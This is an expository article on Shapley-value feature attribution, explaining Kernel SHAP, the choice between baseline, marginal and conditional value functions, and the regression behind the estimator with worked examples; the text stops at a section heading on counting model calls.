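# Kernel SHAP, Related Shapley Estimators and the Role of Reference Data in Explaining a Single Input

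## What a Shapley attribution computes

Shapley attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method gives every part of the input a number, called its attribution, and these numbers add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with every part absent. The rule for dividing this difference among the parts comes from cooperative game theory, and Lloyd Shapley published it in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, an estimator of these attributions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP stands for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

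When a model scores a loan applicant, the applicant or the lender may want to know how much each entry on the form contributed to the score. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this kind of question the attribution problem. The entries are the features. A feature can be a column in a table, or a word, sentence or field in a prompt to a language model. Often the person asking can query the model but cannot see its internals or gradients, in which case the model is called a black box.

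*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. A simple classifier puts her chance of survival at 67%, compared with a prior of 32% for passengers in general. Being female raises her chance, travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. These contributions are easy to compute because the classifier is naive Bayes. It treats features as independent within each class, so, unlike with most models, the logarithm of its prediction splits into one term per feature.

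### One output or the whole model

Explaining one output is different from describing how a model behaves overall. In a linear model with score β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, the coefficient β₁ describes how the model depends on the first feature for every input, while the product β₁x₁ is specific to the input being explained. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that even this product implicitly measures the feature's effect relative to a value of 0, and that somebody might reasonably prefer a different comparison.

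Researchers call the two kinds of explanation local and global. One way to get a global score is to average the local attributions for many inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines global Shapley values this way, as the expected local value over the distribution that generates the data. A global score therefore always involves a population of inputs, while a local attribution involves other inputs only if the rule for handling absent features uses them.

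### Coalitions and the value function

The obvious way to score a feature is leave-one-out, which removes the feature, keeps everything else, and measures how far the output moves. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1, to show why this can fail. If the first value is hidden, the result is still 1, so that value appears to contribute nothing, and the same is true of the second. Both attributions are therefore zero, although the two values are the only reason for the result.

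Leave-one-out tests a feature only when all the others are present. Game theory offers a way to test it with every subset of the others. A coalition is a subset of the players in a game, and the value function v(S) gives what the members of coalition S can achieve together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, uses the example of a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. With two owners of right gloves and one owner of a left glove, any coalition that contains the left glove and at least one right glove has value 1, and every other coalition has value 0. Shapley's solution gives about 67 cents to the owner of the left glove and about 17 cents to each of the others. Leave-one-out would give the owners of right gloves nothing, because either one could leave without reducing the total.

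For a model, the players are the features of the explained input. A coalition S is a set of features that keep their values in that input while the rest count as absent, and v(S) is the model's output in that condition. Chen and colleagues stress that a model does not come with such a function. It takes a complete input and returns a number, with no built-in way to handle a missing loan amount or a missing word, so someone has to define how v treats absent features.

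### The formula

Write F for the set of all features and M for their number. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket holds the change in value when i joins coalition S. The sum runs over every coalition without i, and the fraction in front is the coalition's weight.

The weight on a coalition S is the probability that, when the features are added one at a time in random order, exactly those in S come before i. Of the M! possible orders, |S|!(M−|S|−1)! meet this condition, because the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (M−|S|−1)! ways. Shapley states the definition in this form in 1967, as a player's expected marginal worth when all orders are equally likely. Since i is equally likely to be in any position, every coalition size gets the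 same total weight, 1/M, and the empty coalition alone has as much weight as all the coalitions of any other size combined.

This formula is the only attribution rule that has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. Symmetry means that two features get equal attributions if they make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player property means that a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the value of any coalition. Additivity means that the attributions for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the attributions for each.

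Some accounts list three axioms by grouping the same conditions differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Shapley value*, lists efficiency, symmetry and linearity, with the efficiency axiom also covering null players. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from different conditions. They keep efficiency under the name "local accuracy", add a technical condition on features missing from the original input, and replace additivity with "consistency". Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, the feature's attribution must not fall.

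*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms determine the value of a given game even when they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting its own subgames, the games left when only some of the players take part. Uniqueness therefore does not depend on comparisons with unrelated games. This removes much of the worry about additivity, which may seem an odd requirement when the user has one model, one input and no second game to add.

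A Shapley attribution depends on the value function v. The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the credit once v is chosen, but not which v to choose. For example, the answer to "1 OR 1" is 1, and the credit each input value gets depends on how absent values are handled. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat an absent value as equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected answer with both values absent is then 3/4, which leaves a gain of 1/4 to share, so each value gets 1/8. If absent values are instead replaced with 0, the answer with both absent is 0, the gain is 1, and each value gets 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because there are many possible value functions, the uniqueness result is meaningless as an argument for any one explanation method. That is a little strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the credit for a given v, but they are right that it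 can't settle the choice between 1/8 and 1/2.

### A worked example

Take a model with three features and the score 10ab + 5c. The explained input is (1, 1, 1), which scores 15, and 0 stands in for any absent feature. Three features make eight coalitions:

| Features present | Input to the model | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | 5 |
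| a, b | (1, 1, 0) | 10 |
| a, c | (1, 0, 1) | 5 |
| b, c | (0, 1, 1) | 5 |
| a, b, c | (1, 1, 1) | 15 |

Feature a can join four coalitions. It adds 0 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 10 to {b} (weight 1/6), 0 to {c} (weight 1/6) and 10 to {b, c} (weight 1/3). Its attribution is the weighted sum, 10/6 + 10/3 = 5. The calculation for b is the same with a and b swapped, so b also gets 5. Feature c adds 5 to every coalition it joins, so its attribution is 5 too. The three attributions sum to 15 − 0, as efficiency requires.

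Orders of arrival give the same answer:

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| b, a, c | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b, c, a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c, b, a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Whichever of a and b arrives second collects the whole 10, and each of them arrives second half the time.

The four properties give the result without the formula. Additivity lets us treat 10ab and 5c separately. In 10ab, c is a null player and gets 0, while a and b are symmetric, so each gets 5. In 5c, a and b are null players, so c gets all 5.

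Removing either a or b alone lowers the output by 10, and removing c lowers it by 5, so the leave-one-out scores sum to 25 for an output of 15. Leave-one-out counts two features' joint effect twice when the effect requires both features, as with a and b, and misses it entirely when either feature is enough alone, as in "1 OR 1".

Features a and c get the same attribution in this example, even though c is worth 5 on its own and a is worth nothing without b. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation shows why. They first break the value function down into interactions, each being the part of a coalition's value that none of its smaller subsets explains, and then divide each interaction equally among its members. The only nonzero interactions here are 10 for a and b jointly and 5 for c alone. The final attributions don't show which interactions the shares came from, so a user who sees 5, 5 and 5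 cannot tell this model from one that computes 5a + 5b + 5c.

### Why nobody enumerates the coalitions

M features make 2^M coalitions, because each feature is either in or out. All M attributions can be computed from the same table of coalition values, but filling that table takes at least one model call per coalition in the general case. Ten features need 1,024 calls and twenty need about a million. At a hundred calls a second, twenty features would take around three hours, thirty would take about four months, and a fifty-word prompt with every word as a feature would take more than 350,000 years. If v(S) is an average over, say, a hundred other inputs, these call counts and times grow a hundredfold.

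The structure of some models makes exact attributions easier to compute. Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact attributions take only polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, provided that the values standing in for absent features do not depend on the features kept. They also prove that the computation is hard for several kinds of neural network, even when a single fixed input supplies the values for all absent features, the simplest variant they study. Using one stand-in input instead of a hundred therefore reduces the computation for each coalition by a factor of a hundred but does not reduce the number of coalitions.

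Recent work has raised the practical limit somewhat. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm that groups coalitions by which features are in and which are out, computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output for each group, and splits a group only where the bounds are too loose. The paper compares this algorithm with an optimised enumeration routine from the widely used shap library, on neural networks for tabular data with a background dataset of 100 samples. Enumeration was faster up to 2^20 coalitions, but beyond that it exhausted the graphics card's 48 GB of memory. The new algorithm computed exact values for up to 2^25 coalitions, with a median time of 316 seconds at that size.

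It also solved one image problem with 64 features in 34 seconds, but Boetius and colleagues attribute this to a value function that stayed constant across many coalitions. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not even produce tight bounds. More importantly for a black-box model, it computes the bounds by passing intervals through the network layer by layer, which requires access to the network's internals. A user who can only send inputs and read outputs has to estimate the sum from a small selection of coalitions.

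That leaves two problems, which Chen and colleagues use to sort 24 published algorithms: how to remove a feature, and how to estimate the sum with a manageable amount of computation. Either can go wrong without the other. Suppose we agree to replace absent features with 0 in 10ab + 5c, but sample only the orders (a, b, c) and (a, c, b) to save computation. The estimate is 0 for a and 10 for b, and sampling more orders will correct it. But we can't settle whether each value in "1 OR 1" should get 1/8 or 1/2 by making more model calls, because the answer depends on what "absent" means.

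## How absent features are filled in

A model that takes rows of a table usually needs a value for every feature, so computing a credit model's output "without income" means substituting some other income. A language model, by contrast, can take a prompt with a word deleted. The literature has three main rules for supplying the missing values, and each defines a different value function.

### Three value functions

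Here x is the input being explained, and r is a reference, another input whose values stand in for absent features. The expression f(x_S, r_S̄) is the model's output on a composite input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from r.

The simplest rule uses the same reference for every coalition:

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

When every feature is absent, the model runs on the reference r, so the attributions sum to f(x) − f(r). Sundararajan and Najmi call this single-reference method Baseline Shapley. Each coalition's value can be computed exactly with one model call.

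The marginal value function draws the reference at random and averages the outputs:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here R is a random reference, and r⁽¹⁾ to r⁽ᴷ⁾ are the K inputs in the background sample, often rows of the training data. R is drawn without regard to the values of the features in S. If S contains only the applicant's age, 19, a composite input may combine that age with 35 years of employment taken from a 60-year-old. The absent features all come from the same row, however, which preserves any relationships among them.

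The conditional value function averages only over inputs that match x on the features in S:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

X is a random input from the distribution that produces the data. Under this rule a 19-year-old gets the employment histories of other 19-year-olds.

If the background sample represents the data well, the marginal and conditional rules both start from the model's average output and end at f(x), but they may divide the difference among the features in different ways. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two rules coincide when the features are statistically independent. Independence is the condition that guarantees agreement for every model, but the rules can also agree without it. For example, a model with a constant output gets zeros under both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore overstates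 the result when it says that the rules agree only under independence.

A less common rule draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution, which also breaks the relationships among absent features. Another draws uniformly over each feature's possible values, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did for "1 OR 1". In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compare four rules on two toy hiring models for a moving company. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. One model scores every man 1 and every woman 0. The other gives a score of 1 only to men who lift well. Both models give a score of 1 to the explained input, a man who lifts well.

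| Rule for absent features | Men only: male | Men only: lifting | Both required: male | Both required: lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

These figures are exact, so none of the disagreement comes from sampling. The total to be explained also changes. For the men-only model, the average score in this population is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to explain. A uniform draw makes half the references female, which lowers the average to 0.5 and leaves 0.5 to explain.

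### Why the uniqueness theorem does not choose

Every method in that table satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and additivity, yet the results look very different. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that this is possible because the axioms are conditions on the value function v, while the user wants to know about the model f, and a property of f need not carry over to v.

Under the conditional rule, lifting gets half the credit in the men-only model even though it has no effect on the model's output. Learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1, because every good lifter in this population is a man. Lifting therefore changes v, so the null-player property does not apply to it. Merrick and Taly prove that an irrelevant feature gets zero credit when the references come from a distribution that does not depend on S. Changing such a feature then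 does not change the output for any composite input, so each difference in the Shapley formula is zero.

Symmetry has a similar gap. The model that requires both features treats them identically, and the applicant has a 1 for each, yet the marginal rule gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Merrick and Taly consider this an artefact of how common each value is in the data. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends this kind of result, arguing that if the question is why an output differs from the average, a value far from its own mean should get more credit than one close to it. Being male hardly distinguishes an applicant from a pool that is 90% male. I think this defence works for that question, but not for whether the model weighs the two features equally.

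Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem whose axioms apply to the model itself and add two conditions to the usual ones. Affine scale invariance requires that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the explained input does not lower its attribution. Subject to some technical conditions, single-reference attribution is the only method that satisfies both the usual axioms and these two.

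This is a better argument than the original theorem, but it takes the reference as given, so it doesn't help a user choose one. It also gives little reason to prefer a single reference to many, because averaging over references preserves the dummy property (features the model never uses get zero), linearity and demand monotonicity. Averaging also preserves symmetry if the references are distributed symmetrically in the features concerned. The argument mostly counts against the conditional rule.

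### The marginal attribution as an average

Merrick and Taly prove that a marginal attribution is the average of the single-reference attributions over the same references. The proof needs only the fact that the Shapley formula is a weighted sum. Write w_S for the weight on coalition S. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_i(v_{\text{marg}}) &= \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_R[v_R(S\cup\{i\})] - \mathbb{E}_R[v_R(S)]\bigr) \\
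&= \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\bigl(v_R(S\cup\{i\}) - v_R(S)\bigr)\Bigr] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\phi_i(v_R)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes the definition of the marginal value function, which is the average of v_R over references. The second moves the average outside the sum, which is allowed because the weighted sum is finite. The expression inside the brackets is then the Shapley value for one reference. With a background sample of K inputs, the expectation is the mean of K single-reference attributions.

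The next example uses the model 10ab + 5c again and explains the input (1, 1, 1), but its background sample consists of the two references (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0).

| Features present | Output with reference (0, 1, 0) | Output with reference (1, 0, 0) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a, b | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a, c | 15 | 5 | 10 |
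| b, c | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| a, b, c | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With (0, 1, 0) as the reference, feature b has the same value in both inputs, so it gets 0 and a gets the whole 10 from the product. With (1, 0, 0), a gets 0 and b gets the 10. The attributions are (10, 0, 5) and (0, 10, 5), which average to (5, 5, 5). The last column of the table gives the same answer directly, since each feature adds 5 to every coalition it joins. The single reference (0, 0, 0) also gave this answer earlier, so we can't tell from the averages which comparisons produced them.

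For a linear model, a single reference made of the feature means gives exactly the marginal attributions, no matter how correlated the features are. The attribution of feature j against one reference r is βⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ). By the theorem, the marginal attribution is the average of this over the references, which replaces rⱼ with the feature's mean. This equality isn't guaranteed for nonlinear models.

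The conditional rule does not decompose in this way, and Merrick and Taly leave it outside their framework. It averages over people of the applicant's age when S contains only age, and over people with the applicant's income when S contains only income. Because the set of inputs changes with the coalition, there is no fixed list of references whose attributions we could average.

### A feature and its exact copy

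Lundberg and Lee defined their value function as the conditional average but estimated the marginal average instead, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Researchers still disagree about whether this substitution was a mistake or an accidental correction to the definition. Janzing and colleagues give a small example that illustrates most of the dispute.

Suppose a model takes two features, a and b, and outputs f(a, b) = a. Feature b is a copy of a, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The input to be explained is (1, 1).

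| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1/2 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when b is present and a is absent. The marginal rule draws a as 0 or 1 with equal chance, while the conditional rule sets a to 1, because b = 1 implies a = 1. Under the marginal rule, a gets 1/2 and b gets 0. With the conditional rule, each feature contributes 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so each gets 1/4.

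Janzing and colleagues take this as decisive against the conditional rule, because the model does not use b. But if we replace the model with f = b, the output stays the same on every input that can occur. The conditional attributions both stay at 1/4, while the marginal ones change to 0 and 1/2. The marginal attributions differ between the two models only because the marginal rule evaluates them on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

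A third model outputs a everywhere except at the impossible input (1, 0), where it outputs 10. Its outputs on real inputs are unchanged, so the conditional attributions are still 1/4 each. But the marginal value of {a} rises to 5.5, the average of 10 and 1, so the marginal attribution of a becomes 2.75 and that of b goes from 0 to −2.25.

Perfect copies are rare, but credit moves toward the same split as the correlation between features increases. Suppose a and b are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the model is again f = a. At the input (1, 1), the conditional rule gives 1 − ρ/2 to a and ρ/2 to b. With a correlation of 0.5, b gets a quarter of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. The marginal rule gives 1 to a and 0 to b at every correlation.

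### Inputs that could not occur

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. Its example of the problem with marginal filling has two independent features and an engineered third feature equal to their product. If the first two are present and the third is absent, the marginal rule fills in the third with a value from another row, which will almost never equal the product of the two values kept. The training data contains no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

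Model builders can also exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic composites that Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair.

Merrick and Taly found a milder version of the problem with uniform filling. They explained why a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year gave one person a low score. Capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 under the uniform rule, compared with −0.03 under the marginal rule. Like over 90% of the people in the dataset, this person had no capital gains. But uniform draws almost never produce exactly zero, so nearly every reference had capital gains.

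However, an input that is absent from the data may still be possible. The hiring population contains no women who lift well, so a model that requires applicants to be male and lift well gives every applicant in that population the same score as a model that uses only lifting ability. The conditional rule must therefore give the two models identical attributions, even though only the second would accept a woman who lifts well. The marginal rule distinguishes the models because it tests this missing combination. It attributes 0.05 to being male in the first model and 0 in the second. Deciding whether an unseen combination is impossible or just rare requires knowledge of the world that neither formula provides.

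### The case for each side

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for the conditional rule because v(S) should be a close estimate of the model's output given only the features in S. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, a feature deserves credit for the information it provides, including information about other features. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, still hold this position and report that almost all available software computes only marginal attributions, which they put down to simpler computation and easy-to-use packages.

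Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real-world attribute, such as an applicant's actual income, from the number entered into the model. Income and age may influence each other in the world, but the model's output depends only on the numbers it receives, and setting one of those numbers by hand does not change the others. Setting a number this way is called an intervention in causal inference, and the expected output after intervening on the features in S is the marginal average. This argument does not depend on how income and age are related, because the only causal link it uses is the one from the model's inputs to its output. On this view, the marginal average that Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation is the correct quantity, and Aas and colleagues were mistaken in trying to improve on it.

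Each group's experiments favored its own approach. Aas and colleagues simulated data with known distributions and measured each method's distance from the true conditional attributions. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP did well under independence, but every conditional method they tested beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone sensor readings, and measured the distance from βⱼ(xⱼ − mean of feature j). The marginal method came closer, but that formula is the marginal attribution for a linear model, just as the target in the other experiment was the conditional attribution by definition. The experiments show how accurately each method estimates its own target, but not which target to use.

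Fairness can also be used to argue for either rule. For the men-only hiring model, the conditional rule splits the credit equally between sex and lifting, which would mislead an auditor because the model uses only sex. But suppose a lender's model never receives the applicant's ethnicity and relies on a postcode that predicts it. If we listed ethnicity as a feature, the marginal rule would give it zero credit, while the conditional rule would give it some, which an auditor looking for proxies would want to see.

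Chen and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on the purpose. Marginal attributions describe the function the model computes, which helps with debugging. Conditional attributions describe which information the output depends on, whether directly or through correlated features. In their example, a mortality model did not use body mass index, but conditional attributions still rated it as highly important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. That rating is reasonable as an account of information, though it would be wrong as a description of the model's code. I find their conclusion more convincing than either side's claim that the other has made a conceptual error, but it requires users to know which of the two questions they are asking. It also requires anyone who publishes attributions to state the value function and the reference,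 as Sarpong and Commey advise.

The conditional rule has another problem, whatever the purpose of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues show that its results depend on which redundant features we list. Suppose the model is the product AB, where A and B are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both equal 1 in the explained input. The average output is 1/4, so there is 3/4 to divide, and A and B get 3/8 each. Now suppose we add C, an exact copy of B that the model ignores. The conditional rule raises A's attribution to 5/12 and gives B and C 1/6 each, so the combined credit for B and its copy falls from 3/8 to 1/3, although the model and the input are the same. The marginal rule gives C zero and leaves A and B at 3/8 each.

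Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional attributions for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the two models' attributions. In their example, each separate model has only the feature it uses, while the combined model has both. If both features are listed for every model, the conditional attributions do add up, because conditional averages do. The discrepancy therefore comes from the attributions' sensitivity to which features are listed.

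### Estimating conditional distributions

The marginal rule requires only a set of reference rows, while the conditional rule requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones for every coalition. With twenty features, that is about a million conditional distributions.

The obvious estimate averages the model's output over the rows that match the explained input on S. This fails when features are continuous, because exact matches are rare. Chen and colleagues note that very few people in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case where no value in the explained input appears anywhere else in the data. The only row that matches on any nonempty coalition is then the explained input itself. The first feature added therefore receives the entire difference between the model's output for that input and the average output. Averaging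 over all orderings gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset with ten features is enough to produce this result.

Accepting near matches helps but requires choosing how near a match must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got visibly different attributions. Aas and colleagues weight each row by its distance from the explained input, with a bandwidth that controls how fast the weight falls. A small bandwidth gives noisy estimates because it relies on a handful of rows, while a very large one weights all rows equally, which brings back the marginal average.

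Another approach assumes that the data follows a particular distribution. If the features are jointly normal, a formula gives every conditional distribution from a single estimate of their means and covariances. For the two standardised features with correlation ρ, if a equals x, then b has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². This takes little computation, but it can be badly biased when the data is not normal. Aas and colleagues found that weighting rows worked well when conditioning on a few features and that parametric methods did better when conditioning on more. They therefore also tested a hybrid that weights rows when conditioning on up to three features and uses a parametric method for more than three.

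More flexible methods train another model. A generative model can learn to produce plausible values for the absent features, and the user then averages the original model's output over many completed inputs. A surrogate model instead learns to predict the original model's output from the features in S alone. Because the conditional average minimizes squared error, a well-trained surrogate approximates v(S) directly. Chen and colleagues consider these methods the most promising and prefer surrogates in practice because each coalition takes only one evaluation.

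These ways of estimating the conditional average all add a second statistical model, whose errors carry over into the attributions. Chen and colleagues note that these errors are hard to measure because the true conditional averages are unknown outside simple synthetic data. By contrast, rows drawn at random from the data give an unbiased estimate of the marginal average, and making that estimate more precise only requires more model calls.

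## How Kernel SHAP works

Kernel SHAP turns the sum over coalitions into a regression. It runs the model on a selection of coalitions, fits a linear formula to the results, and returns the formula's coefficients as the attributions. This is justified because the coefficients are provably the Shapley values if the regression covers every coalition and gives each the right weight.

### Shapley values as regression coefficients

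Consider a simplified version of the value function in which each feature adds a fixed amount whenever it is present:

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j$$

If features interact, no formula of this kind can match v at every coalition. The regression therefore looks for the coefficients with the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_M} \sum_{S \subseteq F} k(M,|S|)\,\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad k(M,s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

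Here s is the number of features in the coalition, and k is the Shapley kernel, the weighting function that gives the method its name.

The denominator of k is zero for the empty coalition and for the full one, so both have infinite weight. This means that the formula has to match them perfectly, which amounts to two constraints:

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j = v(F)$$

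Together, the two equations guarantee efficiency. Software can use them to eliminate two of the unknowns, as Lundberg and Lee suggest, or replace the infinite weights with a large number. *Simple Kernel SHAP*, a notebook in the SHAP documentation, uses 10,000.

Lundberg and Lee developed this regression from LIME, an earlier method that also fits a linear formula to a model's outputs on altered copies of one input. LIME chooses its weights heuristically. Lundberg and Lee found that the solution would satisfy their conditions for a fair attribution if they used the Shapley kernel for the weights, squared error, and no penalty on the coefficients. While preparing the paper, they discovered that econometrics already had an equivalent result, which Jullum and colleagues trace to a 1988 paper by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau.

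### Why these weights give Shapley values

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, solve the full regression in closed form. Let Tᵢ be the sum of k(M,|S|)·v(S) over all coalitions that contain feature i, leaving out the full coalition, and let T̄ be the average of these sums over the M features. Their solution then becomes

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(F) - v(\varnothing)}{M} + \frac{M}{M-1}\,\bigl(T_i - \bar T\bigr)$$

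Each feature starts with an equal share of the total. It then gains credit if the weighted values of the coalitions containing it are above average, and loses credit if they are below.

We can check this against the Shapley formula by finding the number that multiplies v(S) for one coalition S of size s. If S contains feature i, then v(S) appears once in Tᵢ, and it contributes a share s/M to T̄ because it appears in the sums of all s members. The multiplier is

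$$\frac{M}{M-1}\Bigl(1-\frac{s}{M}\Bigr)k(M,s) = \frac{1}{s\binom{M}{s}} = \frac{(s-1)!\,(M-s)!}{M!}$$

This is the weight that the Shapley formula gives to feature i joining the other s − 1 members. If S does not contain i, only T̄ matters, and the multiplier is −s!(M−s−1)!/M!. The Shapley formula subtracts v(S) with the same weight when i joins S. The empty and full coalitions have weight 1/M in both formulas, so the two formulas agree term by term.

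With three features, the kernel gives single features a weight of 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3 and pairs a weight of 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3. With four, the weights are 1/4 for single features, 3/(6·2·2) = 1/8 for pairs, and 1/4 for triples. The differences grow quickly with the number of features. With twenty, each single-feature coalition has a weight of 0.05, and each ten-feature coalition about one millionth.

With M = 20 features, a coalition of ten gets much less weight than a single feature, partly because there are 184,756 coalitions of ten. Their combined weight is also smaller. All the coalitions of size s together have a weight of (M−1)/(s(M−s)), which is 1 for single features and 0.19 for groups of ten. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a documentation page for the explanation library Alibi, gives the intuition that we learn most about a feature from coalitions that leave out only that feature or everything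 except it.

### Checking the worked example

For the model 10ab + 5c, with the explained input (1, 1, 1) and the reference (0, 0, 0), the attributions of a, b and c are each 5. The table compares the formula 5a + 5b + 5c with the value function.

| Features present | Weight | v(S) | Formula | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1/3 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| b | 1/3 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
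| c | 1/3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| a, b | 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| a, c | 1/3 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| b, c | 1/3 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| a, b, c | infinite | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The weighted squared error is 100/3. To see whether other coefficients would do better, change them to 5 + x, 5 + y and 5 + z. The total must stay at 15, so x + y + z = 0. The weighted squared error is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[100 + 2(x^2 + y^2 + z^2)\bigr]$$

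Any change makes the error larger, so 5, 5 and 5 is the solution. The remaining error of 100/3 comes from the product 10ab, which a formula without interactions cannot reproduce.

Other weights would give other attributions. For example, a method that favors inputs close to the explained one might keep both constraints but give pairs twice the weight of single features. The solution would then be about 5.56 for a and b and 3.89 for c, even though c adds 5 to every coalition it joins. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of Lundberg and Lee's paper, likewise reports that replacing LIME's exponential kernel with the Shapley kernel significantly changes how the regression distributes nonlinear effects.

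For a linear model, the weights make no difference because the formula fits every coalition exactly. The SHAP notebook compares a short brute-force program with the library's own routine on a linear model with four features, and the attributions match to every printed digit. This is a useful check of the code, but the attributions would also match if the kernel were wrong.

### The algorithm

With twenty features, the full regression has more than a million coalitions. Kernel SHAP fits it to a sample of them instead. In its basic form, with the marginal value function, it works as follows:

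1. Run the model on the explained input to get v(F), and on every row of the background sample to get v(∅), the average output.
2. Draw a coalition size s between 1 and M − 1, with probability proportional to (M−1)/(s(M−s)). Then choose s features at random. Repeat until there are enough coalitions.
3. For each coalition and each background row, build the composite input.
4. Run the model on all the composite inputs.
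5. For each coalition, average the outputs over the background rows. This average is the estimate of v(S).
6. Fit the linear formula to these estimates under the two constraints, and return the coefficients φ₁ to φ_M.

Step 2 already draws coalitions in proportion to their kernel weights, so step 6 does not apply those weights again. Step 6 gives every draw equal weight, so a coalition drawn three times counts three times.

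Every coalition's value helps estimate all M attributions, so the regression uses model calls efficiently. In the 2016 paper, a penalized version of the regression was much more accurate than averaging over random orders of arrival for two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and the other using only 3 of 100.

The result also equals the average of the attributions computed against each background row separately, by the theorem on marginal attributions. Herren and colleagues derive this from the regression for the case where every row uses the same coalitions.

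### Counting the model calls

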